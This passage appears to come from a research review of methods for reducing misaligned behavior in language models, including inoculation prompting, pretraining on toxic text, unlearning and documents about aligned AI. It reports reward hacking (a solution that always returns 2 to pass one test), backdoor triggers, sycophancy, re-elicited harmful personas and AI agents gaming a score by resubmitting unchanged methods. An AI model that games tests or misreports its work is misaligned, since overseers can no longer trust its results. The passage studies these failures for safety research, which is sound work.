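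In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programming problems whose solutions all cheated. One problem asks for a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor, and its only visible test checks that the answer for 10 is 2. The training solution always returns 2, so it passes that test and fails most others.

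Without a label, the model learned to cheat. The researchers then added instructions asking for code that would pass the visible test and fail on other inputs. With two of the four instructions, the model later solved more problems correctly than it had before training, although it had trained on no honest solutions. The researchers think it learned the programming language and the answer format from the cheating examples without learning to cheat.

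Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, repeated the coding test on newer models with a stronger version of the method. Half of their training examples had the label and showed cheating, and the other half were clean. These are the shares of new problems on which each model cheated:

| Model | Trained without label | Trained with label and clean examples | Same model, label typed back | Original model, label typed |
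|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% | 40.1% |

The label accounts for only part of the large drop from the first column to the second, because the clean examples also taught the models to write honest code. The last two columns, which include close variants of the label, show what happens when a user asks for the behavior again, which is a separate problem.

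### Why an expected trait spreads less

Tan and colleagues attribute the effect to how surprising the training examples are. A model that normally answers in English has to change a lot to predict Spanish answers. If an instruction to speak Spanish comes first, Spanish answers are already likely, so training is less likely to change how the model behaves in other contexts. The educational reason given for insecure code in Betley and colleagues' experiment probably worked the same way.

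Wichers and colleagues put this into a simple formula. For a given behavior,

rise in ordinary use = *k* × (*T* − *E*)

*T* is how often the training examples show the behavior, *E* is how often the model shows it before training when instructed to, and *k* is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose every training example shows cheating, so *T* is 100%, and half of any change carries over, so *k* is 0.5. If the model cheats 10% of the time when instructed to before training, cheating in ordinary use rises by 0.5 × (100 − 10) = 45 points. If it cheats 90% of the time when instructed to, the rise is only 5 points.

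The formula predicts that an instruction will inoculate better if it brings out more of the behavior before training. Wichers and colleagues found this in four tests, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals. A prompt that relied on such an invented association inoculated the model only after it had learned the association, which is good evidence that the prompt's meaning matters.

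None of the cheating instructions got the untrained Qwen-2-7B to cheat, so *E* was zero and expectation does not explain why they worked. Wichers and colleagues suspect that the model was bad at following instructions before training. It may have learned during training to connect the cheating with an instruction that described it.

### How much any added prompt would do

An inoculation prompt also makes the training examples look different from ordinary use, and that difference could reduce *k* regardless of the prompt's meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization. A model that always sees the same sentence in training may associate everything it learns with that sentence, including what the developers want it to learn.

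They tested this in seven settings, some with irrelevant prompts such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise". These sometimes suppressed traits too, and one significantly reduced emergent misalignment in the insecure code setting. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Rewording the prompt thousands of times usually brought back the wanted trait, but in most settings it also brought back some of the unwanted one.

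Riché and Warncke also note that some inoculation prompts ask for exactly what the training examples contain. The model then has almost nothing left to learn, good or bad, so a low rate of misbehavior may only mean that the training had little effect.

These results weaken the case for inoculation but don't explain the whole effect. In Wichers and colleagues' coding test, instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse than instructions to cheat. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo prompt that closely resembled one of their effective prompts but didn't mention errors in the code, and it didn't prevent emergent misalignment. Riché and Warncke mostly used smaller models and trained each version only once. They conclude that conditionalization causes part of the effect in at least some cases, but they can't determine how much.

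A larger experiment supports the defenders. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters to give dangerous advice, using 64 versions of an inoculation prompt to limit conditionalization. Inoculation still substantially reduced misaligned answers. System prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) containing a made-up term did not reduce misaligned answers in a model that had never learned the term's meaning.

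### Knowing the behavior in advance

Developers can write an inoculation prompt only for behavior they expect, and reward hacking often surprises them because the model finds a loophole they overlooked. Wichers and colleagues list this among the method's limits, along with signs that its effect can fade with longer training.

A general prompt can help when developers don't know exactly what is wrong with their training data, but they still have to guess the kind of problem. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, reward hacking and odd tastes in art with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which reduced emergent misalignment in all three cases. They also tested a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A prompt describing the assistant as evil only when an unusual token appeared largely disabled the trigger, even though it didn't identify the token.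 A prompt that called the assistant evil without mentioning any trigger was much less effective.

Small changes in wording can also greatly weaken a prompt. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it praised users for correct mathematics, which also taught it to accept wrong answers. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this problem. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective. A developer who can measure the behavior can try several prompts and keep the best, but can't do this for behavior nobody has noticed.

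### Harmful requests and returning behavior

Inoculation trains a model to misbehave when asked, so it could make the model more obedient to people who ask for harmful things. It made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to follow instructions requesting the bad behavior. One of the two, Qwen 2.5 7B, also complied more with unrelated harmful requests. The researchers suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such requests.

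In Africa and Holmes' tests, inoculated models cheated less often on request than models given ordinary training on the same cheating examples. When the prompt included the label, or something close to it, the inoculated Qwen3.6-27B cheated on 75.6% of problems. This was more than twice the original model's rate, but the same model trained without inoculation cheated on 96.1% when given the label. Gemma-4-31B already cheated 96.9% of the time on request before any of this training.

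Accidental triggers are a more serious concern, because a user can produce one without wanting anything harmful. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose fine-tuning led them to identify as Adolf Hitler. Models trained with one inoculation prompt never did so in ordinary use, but did so 90% of the time when the prompt was used again. Training with another inoculation prompt reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 6%, but some seemingly harmless system prompts raised the rate again, including one that told the model to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character.

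*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible reason why some prompts bring a behavior back after inoculated training. These prompts put the model in an internal state close to its state during that training. This similarity predicted the behavior's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did, although the evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviors. Developers who look for dangerous prompts by their wording could therefore miss some.

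Africa and Holmes replaced the English label with a new token that users can't type. They first taught the model what the token meant, and they deleted the token after training. After Qwen was trained this way on reckless sports advice, typing the old English label produced misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, compared with 32% after inoculation with that label. The new token also worked against reward hacking but failed against sycophancy and harassment. With access to the models' parameters, the researchers could still find strings that restored much of the reckless behavior in Gemma and some of it in OLMo.

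Developers already use inoculation despite these limits. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used it in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and has tested it on reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

### Why less agreement isn't correction

Inoculation also works poorly against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) repeated the mathematics test on a rebuilt set of problems that made shortcuts harder. It tried 16 inoculation prompts in two positions, with four training runs each.

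Prompts placed after the user's message reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.9 percentage points on average, and the best prompt reduced it by 55.3 points. But the models gave a genuine correction less than 0.6% of the time in every condition. Instead, they refused the task, gave no usable answer, avoided taking a position, or appeared to disagree while repeating the user's mistake.

Wichers and colleagues measured how often a model confirmed a user's wrong answer and, separately, how often it solved a problem when the user had not suggested an answer. A model that neither confirmed nor corrected wrong answers would do well on both measures, so they could easily have missed a failure to correct users.

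The failure makes sense if inoculation works by keeping a trait from spreading. The users in Wichers and colleagues' training conversations were always right, so the model had no examples of a polite correction to learn from. In the Spanish and capitals case, the model could fall back on English, its default, and in the cheating case it could fall back on honest code. If a model doesn't already tend to correct people, its developers would have to teach it to.

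### Tests before post-training

Most of the evidence for inoculation comes from fine-tuning finished or nearly finished models, but most of the harmful text that worries people enters during pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues applied part of the method earlier, during midtraining. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a quarantine mode, which they represented with a new token. They later fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice with that token in the system prompt, then tested it without the token.

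The model with this midtraining gave dangerous advice in 21% of its answers, compared with 49% for a model without it, and its rate of misalignment on other tests was 17% rather than 41%. It still learned harmless features of the training examples, such as writing in German. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced dangerous advice more and did about as well on the other tests, without the extra training stage.

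The method was also hard to control. It didn't work consistently at 30 billion parameters and had mixed results at 550 billion. Adding more documents eventually made things worse. In a separate series of runs, dangerous advice was least common with 300 million tokens, at 26%, and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned the many descriptions of misbehaving AI better than the condition attached to them. If so, a model pretrained on labelled harmful text could also learn the text and neglect the label.

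The harmful behavior could also be triggered without the special token. When the system prompt told the model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode", dangerous advice rose from 21% to 51%. Even documents in which the AI, when in quarantine mode, relates everything to baking reduced misalignment somewhat, so the benefit did not come only from the warnings about bad behavior.

Reinforcement learning gave a more encouraging result. When the researchers rewarded models only for dangerous advice, a varied set of quarantine documents kept misalignment low outside quarantine in every run, while ordinary inoculation prompting failed to do so in at least one. That advantage disappeared when they also rewarded the models for following formatting instructions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not inoculate models against the emergent misalignment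 that follows reward hacking.

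## The case for correcting the model after pretraining

Some researchers would leave harmful text in pretraining, unlabelled, and rely on post-training to correct the model's behavior. In their view, broad exposure gives a model its understanding of people, including cruel ones, and later training determines how the model acts. Most people use only the finished assistant, so what the base model would write matters less.

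Meta took this position with its open-weight Llama 2 models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company chose not to scrub toxic text from the pretraining data, partly so that the models could learn to recognize hate speech and partly to avoid accidentally erasing some groups of people from the data. A classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents as at least 50% likely to be toxic. Models trained on less heavily filtered text reportedly needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe in post-training. That claim is central to the case for correction, but the paper's discussion of pretraining gives no figures for it. The base models did no better than their competitors on toxicity tests, and Meta suspected that the light filtering was the reason.

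In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger version of the idea by adding measured amounts of toxic text to pretraining data. They cite evidence that post-training tends to bypass a model's ability to write toxic text rather than remove it. If the ability will remain anyway, they argue, developers may do better to give the model a clear concept of toxicity that later training can target and suppress.

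### Why a rare concept is hard to isolate

Models seem to represent many concepts as directions in their internal activity. They have more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* other than *i*

Each direction *v* has length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two of them. An entanglement of 0 means the concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as one of them.

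Suppose a model represents three concepts as lines in two dimensions. If the lines are evenly spaced, each pair is 60° apart and every concept has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are only 20° apart and the third is 80° from both, the close pair have an entanglement of 0.94 and the third has 0.17. Pushing the model's activity 10 units along the third line then moves it only 1.7 units along the others, but pushing it 10 units along one of the close pair moves it 9.4 units along the neighbor. If toxicity overlaps that much with another concept, such as medical vocabulary, suppressing toxicity will damage that concept too.

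To see what affects entanglement, the researchers trained a tiny model with four dimensions on 12 repeating sequences from three artificial sources. With 12 directions in four dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more. They varied how much data one source supplied and trained each version ten times. When that source supplied little, its sequences were much more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell toward the others' average of about 0.8.

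Filtered web text contains little toxic language, so a model trained on it might represent toxic language in an equally tangled way. Twelve artificial sequences aren't enough to establish this, but they suggested a hypothesis that the researchers could test on real text.

### Adding 4chan to clean web text

Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. Every version received the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The researchers added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the training text. The total therefore ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice. They considered 25% excessive, but included it to find where any benefit would end.

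The added 4chan posts hardly affected general ability. Average accuracy on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 51% or 52%. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, models trained on equal amounts of text scored 31.2% with no 4chan data, 32.8% with 20% 4chan data and 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so these models knew too little for MMLU to reveal much damage. The models became steadily better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan data rose.

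The researchers also looked for a clearer concept of toxicity inside the models. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether its input text is toxic. They fitted one probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The texts came from Toxigen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups.

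On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the clean model (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18). That gain is small, but the model trained on 4chan data also had more heads whose probes were exceptionally accurate. Those heads matter most for steering because the researchers steered only the 30 best.

### What each correction achieved

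Li and colleagues compared several corrections by having the models continue 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished texts that tend to draw out toxic continuations. Perspective API, an automatic rater, scored the continuations from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text.

The simplest correction was a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased text. Steering, at one of three strengths, shifted the activity of the 30 heads away from toxicity while the model wrote. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and two tagging methods that Prabhumoye and colleagues developed for pretraining, one using toxicity scores and the other labels in words.

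Corrections can also make a model worse at predicting text, so the researchers measured each model's loss (its average prediction penalty per token) on ordinary web text. A loss of 2.60 corresponds to a typical probability of 7.4% for the correct next token, a loss of 2.88 to 5.6%, and a loss of 3.23 to 4.0%.

| Correction | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
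|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
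| Tags with scores | 22.0 | – | 28.3 | – | 2.71 | – |
| Tags in words | 19.0 | – | 30.1 | – | 2.73 | – |

Before any correction, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model trained without it, but it was less toxic after every correction that the researchers applied to both. Weak steering lowered the 4chan model's Toxigen score from 49.5 to 16.3, while the clean model's score fell only from 41.4 to 36.3. The benefit peaked at 10% 4chan. With larger shares, steered models became more toxic again, though still less so than the steered clean model.

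The DPO results are perhaps the best evidence for the idea, because the losses of the two models are nearly equal and DPO is a standard part of post-training. DPO lowered the Toxigen score by 22 points in the model trained with 4chan data and by less than 3 points in the clean model. Even with only 5% 4chan data, a model scored 33.9 after DPO, compared with 38.9 for the clean one, and its loss was no higher.

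The toxic text helped supervised fine-tuning much less. Fine-tuning removed about 12 points of toxicity from the model trained with 4chan posts, but those posts had added 8 of those points, and the final difference from the clean model was under 2 points. DPO trains on contrasts between better and worse answers, so it may make more use of a model's ability to tell them apart, though the experiment doesn't test this.

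### Comparing the corrections at equal cost

Steering at the same strength raised the loss of the model trained with 4chan data more than that of the clean model. The increase was 0.23 compared with 0.12 under medium steering, and 0.61 compared with 0.28 under strong steering. Comparing the two models at equal strength therefore exaggerates the benefit of the toxic text.

At similar losses, which is the fairer comparison, the model trained with 4chan data has a large advantage on Toxigen. It scored 8.2 with medium steering at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model scored 19.8 even with strong steering, at a loss of 2.88.

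On Real Toxicity Prompts, most of the advantage disappears. The clean model did slightly better, scoring 13.3 to the 4chan model's 14.3. Gentler steering still favored the model with 4chan data, which scored 20.1 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model scored 20.4 at 2.72. The researchers had fitted their probes to Toxigen texts, which would help explain why steering worked so much better on Toxigen if the steering directions came from those probes. DPO did not rely on the probes and produced a bigger gap between the models on Real Toxicity Prompts than on Toxigen.

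Steering did more damage to the model trained with 4chan data, which is also hard to reconcile with the theory about entanglement. Steering along a less entangled direction should do less damage. But the same setting may have pushed that model further, so the result doesn't refute the theory.

On Toxigen, at losses of about 2.7, both tagging methods beat fine-tuning and DPO on clean text by a wide margin, but they achieved little on Real Toxicity Prompts. The table groups them with the clean models, which had little toxic text to tag. It has no result for tagging the 4chan posts, which would have combined exposure with labels. The experiment therefore can't show whether correction works better than labelling.

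Li and colleagues also attacked the models with an automated search for prompts that would make them comply with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded for 80% of requests on the clean model and 82% on the model trained with 4chan data. Strong steering reduced this to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the steered models is only 15 requests, which could easily be chance. Strong steering also left the 4chan model much worse at predicting text, so it may have failed to comply with some requests because it was less capable.

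### Limits of the 4chan experiment

The models in the experiment were tiny and their training was short. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, more than 200 times as many as any of them. A larger model has more dimensions and trains on far more examples of everything, so it might form a clear concept of toxicity from the small amount of toxic text in ordinary web data. In that case, adding more toxic text would bring little benefit.

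The doses of 4chan also started at 5%, far above the share of toxic text a developer gets by not filtering. Toxic documents made up about 0.2% of Llama 2's pretraining text, and Mendu and colleagues, using a different classifier, put the share in three web collections at 2% to 4%. The experiment therefore supports deliberately adding toxic text, but only indirectly supports leaving in what is already there.

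All the added text came from one forum, 4chan, which has its own slang and manners. A model could learn the 4chan poster as a distinct character, and post-training might only have to make that character less likely. Abuse scattered through otherwise ordinary text might be harder to isolate.

Perhaps most importantly, Li and colleagues measured only rude and hateful language. They did not test whether models deceived anyone or misused software tools as agents, and they leave other kinds of unwanted text to future research. The same approach could turn out badly for text about AI deception, because a clearer concept of how to evade its developers' monitoring might give a model new power to do harm, while a clearer concept of an insult gives it little.

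The benefit also lasts only while the correction is applied. People who download an open-weight model can leave out the steering, and they would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had trained it on clean text.

Even for toxicity, other researchers prefer to work on the training text. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that estimates which tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their effect during training. In the best case, the resulting models were about a third as toxic as models corrected with DPO or similar methods. DPO also did little for the clean model in the 4chan experiment, which makes that gap less surprising. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) argues that later correction cannot completely suppress toxicity, and proposes having a language model rewrite toxic passages while keeping their meaning. With GPT2-XL, a small and old model, this lowered the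 probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18. Neither figure comes from a comparison with a model deliberately trained on more toxic text and then corrected with DPO.

### Ten failures that AI agents reduced

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that post-training can change more than rude language. They had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy, power seeking, reward hacking, social bias and privacy violations.

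Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and used the score to choose what to try next. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the tests. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

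Each method's score on a test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, a model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gives 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. If a method fails to improve even one test, its overall score is zero. This discourages methods that only teach a model to pass a particular test.

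According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For deception, the average over several runs was 85%. All ten failures also became less common on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the trained models did better than the originals for almost every failure. But when the agents optimized for just one test, the improvement did not generalize.

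The agents also beat 28 experienced researchers, who had proposed methods for seven of the failures. But each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison is stronger evidence that useful corrections are easy to find than that the agents had better ideas.

About three quarters of the methods trained the model on its own output, so they relied on abilities it already had. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on answers it had written without giving in to the user. This fits the view that pretraining builds a range of possible behavior and later training selects from it. It doesn't show that harmful text helped build that range, because Chen and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data.

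They also tried the approach on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, had about 60 hours to improve it. Sonnet 5's best solution used about 2,400 training examples, whereas Llama 2's developers used over 1.4 million human judgments. The solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The result is impressive but narrow, because Sonnet 5 optimized for the same simulated conversations that supplied the final score, and these covered only the ten failures. The early version had also already received some training on good behavior.

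A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method.

All ten failures have tests, so the study provides limited evidence about correction in general. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research on questions without reliable tests could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then trust a correction that had not worked. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

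### Why unlearning is hard

Correction has a much weaker record when the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge. Researchers call this unlearning, but Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term overstates what has been achieved. Unlearning a set of documents originally meant producing a model that behaves like one retrained from scratch without them. Many papers instead measure whether the model fails to give the expected answers. A model that refuses every question about a novelist would do well on such a test, whereas a retrained model might still get some answers partly right. The test can't distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has learned not to express it.

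In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used harmless knowledge to demonstrate the difference between a model that never learned something and one trained to behave as if it hadn't. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

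A third model started from random parameters and copied the same output. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Both copies matched the original closely, so the most likely reason for the difference is that the bilingual model's parameters still held traces of its first training. The researchers got the same result in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills.

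*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse unlearning. This is a serious problem for open-weight models. Even when unlearning works, it may remove useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

Newer methods are more durable. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) found that earlier methods mostly change parts of the model's internal activity that harmful and harmless text share. This damages ordinary abilities, and fine-tuning on similar text easily reverses the change because it acts on the same parts. The paper's own method concentrates on what is specific to the unwanted text. After fine-tuning meant to restore that material, it still outperformed five established methods in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, which covered abuse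 and sycophancy as well as dangerous knowledge.

However, the remaining effect on abuse was modest. In an example from Sondej and colleagues, unlearning lowered the probability of each token in a harmful answer by 13%. They note that these reductions multiply, so a 50-token answer keeps only 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, of its original probability. But this figure applies to one exact wording, and the model could give a different harmful answer instead.

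A method that removes knowledge effectively may also fail to remove harmful behavior. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that an approach designed for dangerous knowledge worked poorly on toxicity, which involves many of a model's layers at once.

The random copy in the Korean experiment suggests a more reliable solution, which is to suppress the knowledge and then train a new model to imitate the result. Lee and colleagues found a cheaper compromise that starts from a damaged version of the old model:

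new starting parameters = (1 − *α*) × old parameters + *αβ* × random noise

Setting *α* to 0 keeps the old parameters, and setting both *α* and *β* to 1 starts from scratch. More damage makes the removal more durable but requires more training to repair. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered text, with 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining took. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which would suit a developer who discovers a problem late. A developer who knows in advance what to exclude can filter it out with far less computing, as O'Brien and colleagues did with text about biological threats.

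## Whether the effects of pretraining text outlast post-training

Supporters of filtering and labelling expect pretraining text to keep affecting the model after post-training, while supporters of correction expect post-training to override most of that effect. Tice and colleagues tested this most directly by training models on different text about AI and then giving them all the same post-training.

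### Models with different text about AI

Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion in midtraining. One model got the unfiltered text. For another, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI companies, language models or fictional villains such as HAL 9000, along with documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including a lot of neutral writing about AI, and the researchers repeated other documents to replace it.

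The remaining models were trained on the unfiltered text plus extra documents. The researchers had language models write these documents based on 2,671 of the test scenarios. Each scenario had about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the misaligned action and about as many in which it takes the aligned one. They included news articles, research papers, lectures, science fiction and film plots. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents, so they test whether a model learned anything beyond the situations in the documents.

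Some models received 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, about 1% of their training text, spread over pretraining and midtraining. Others received 0.5 billion, either during midtraining or in a short stage after it. Post-training was supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on about 260,000 pairs of answers. The table shows the share of misaligned choices. For the last two columns, a prompt described each model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

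| Text about AI | Before post-training, matched scenarios | Before, unmatched | After post-training, matched | After, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Misaligned AI added after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
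| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 14% | 13% |
| Aligned AI added after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

After identical post-training, the unfiltered model made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had received documents about aligned AI throughout. That gap is the clearest evidence that the effects of text from before post-training can outlast it. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

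Much of the unfiltered model's improvement came from the prompt. When the prompt mentioned only an AI assistant, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 41% of the time, only slightly less than the 45% before post-training.

Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, at a cost of about $35,000 per run. Their margins of error come from varying the wording of the questions and the order of the options, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Their post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which most leading developers use heavily.

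### What a score near 50% means

Each scenario has two options, so a model that guessed would make misaligned choices 50% of the time. The unfiltered base model's 45% may therefore reflect confusion more than a bad tendency. Suppose it guesses on 80% of the questions and picks the misaligned option on a quarter of the rest. Its misalignment rate is then 40% + 5% = 45%. If the filtered model guesses on only 24% of the questions and also picks the misaligned option on a quarter of the rest, its rate is 12% + 19% = 31%. In that case, filtering would have reduced the guessing without changing the model's underlying tendency.

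The evidence on guessing is mixed. The unfiltered model was the most likely to favor an option because of its position in the list, which suggests it was guessing. On separate personality questions, however, the filtered model's answers were the closest to chance, and Tice and colleagues suspect it had learned little about how an AI system should behave. Guessing can't explain scores as far from 50% as 9% or 74%, so the added documents did change the models' answers.

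A capable model can also easily tell which option is misaligned. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. A low misalignment score may therefore only mean that a model recognizes the answer its developers want.

### What each position can claim

Filtering reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, and from 40% to 22% in the unmatched scenarios, without any good examples being added. After post-training, and with the prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, that advantage shrank to 6 and 8 points. Filtering also added little once a model had the documents about aligned AI. After post-training, models with both made misaligned choices 7% of the time, compared with 9% for the documents alone.

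Supporters of labelling can point out that many of those documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action, then rejects it and explains why. The model therefore learns about the bad option together with the case against it. The rewritten web pages in *Safety Pretraining* had the same purpose. However, Tice and colleagues added new text instead of labelling existing text, and a developer who filters could add the same text.

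The documents also had to be specific. Classic novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, did much less to reduce misaligned choices. This may be because most of the words in a novel concern plot and scenery, or because a model of this size can't generalize from an AI character's behavior in an adventure story to a decision about its own successor.

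The most surprising result in the table supports the case for correction. The model that received documents about misaligned AI throughout fell from 51% to 21%, well below the unfiltered model, which had never received them. This resembles the experiment in which adding 4chan posts made a small model easier to correct. OLMo 2 7B, a published model trained without any of these documents, scored 8% in the matched scenarios with the same prompt. It differs from the experimental models in both pretraining and post-training, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of correction, but a model can evidently do well on this test without the added documents.

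Post-training removed more than half of the increase in misaligned behavior caused by adding text about misaligned AI, but a developer couldn't count on it to remove the rest. Models given a tenth as much of this text near the end of training were still at 42% and 43% after post-training, about 9 points worse than the model trained on unfiltered data.

### An unexposed group and its base rate

In the terms used for families, the filtered model is the unexposed group, like the initiators (families in which only the child was maltreated), and its 31% is the base rate. Judging by the difference between the two models, text about AI accounts for 14 of the unfiltered model's 45 points, or less than a third. The risk ratio is 1.4 in the matched scenarios and 1.8 in the others.

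The remaining 31% could come from guessing, from text about AI that the filter missed, or from the many stories in which people lie, scheme and cling to power. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these sources.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of unfavorable writing about AI, because the filter removed neutral and favorable writing too. The 14 points measure the combined effect of all three.

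The percentages also measure different things. The 19% is the share of parents without a history who have a maltreated child, while the filtered model's 31% is the share of scenarios in which that one model chose badly.

### Dose and timing

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the timing of exposure apparently mattered more than the amount, with recent text having the stronger influence. Before post-training, adding 5.5 billion tokens about misaligned AI throughout training raised misaligned choices by 6 points, while adding 0.5 billion at the very end raised them by 29. For documents about aligned AI, the small amount added late worked as well after post-training as the large amount, at least when the model was prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers can therefore add such documents to an existing base model instead of training a new one.

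Tice and colleagues mention the possibility that early exposure to misaligned text gave the model a clearer concept of misalignment, which post-training could then suppress. But the model's misaligned choices had already fallen sharply at the start of midtraining, while it was still receiving the same share of such documents, and the researchers found no explanation for the drop. Something other than post-training evidently contributed too, and it may have been chance, since there was only one run.

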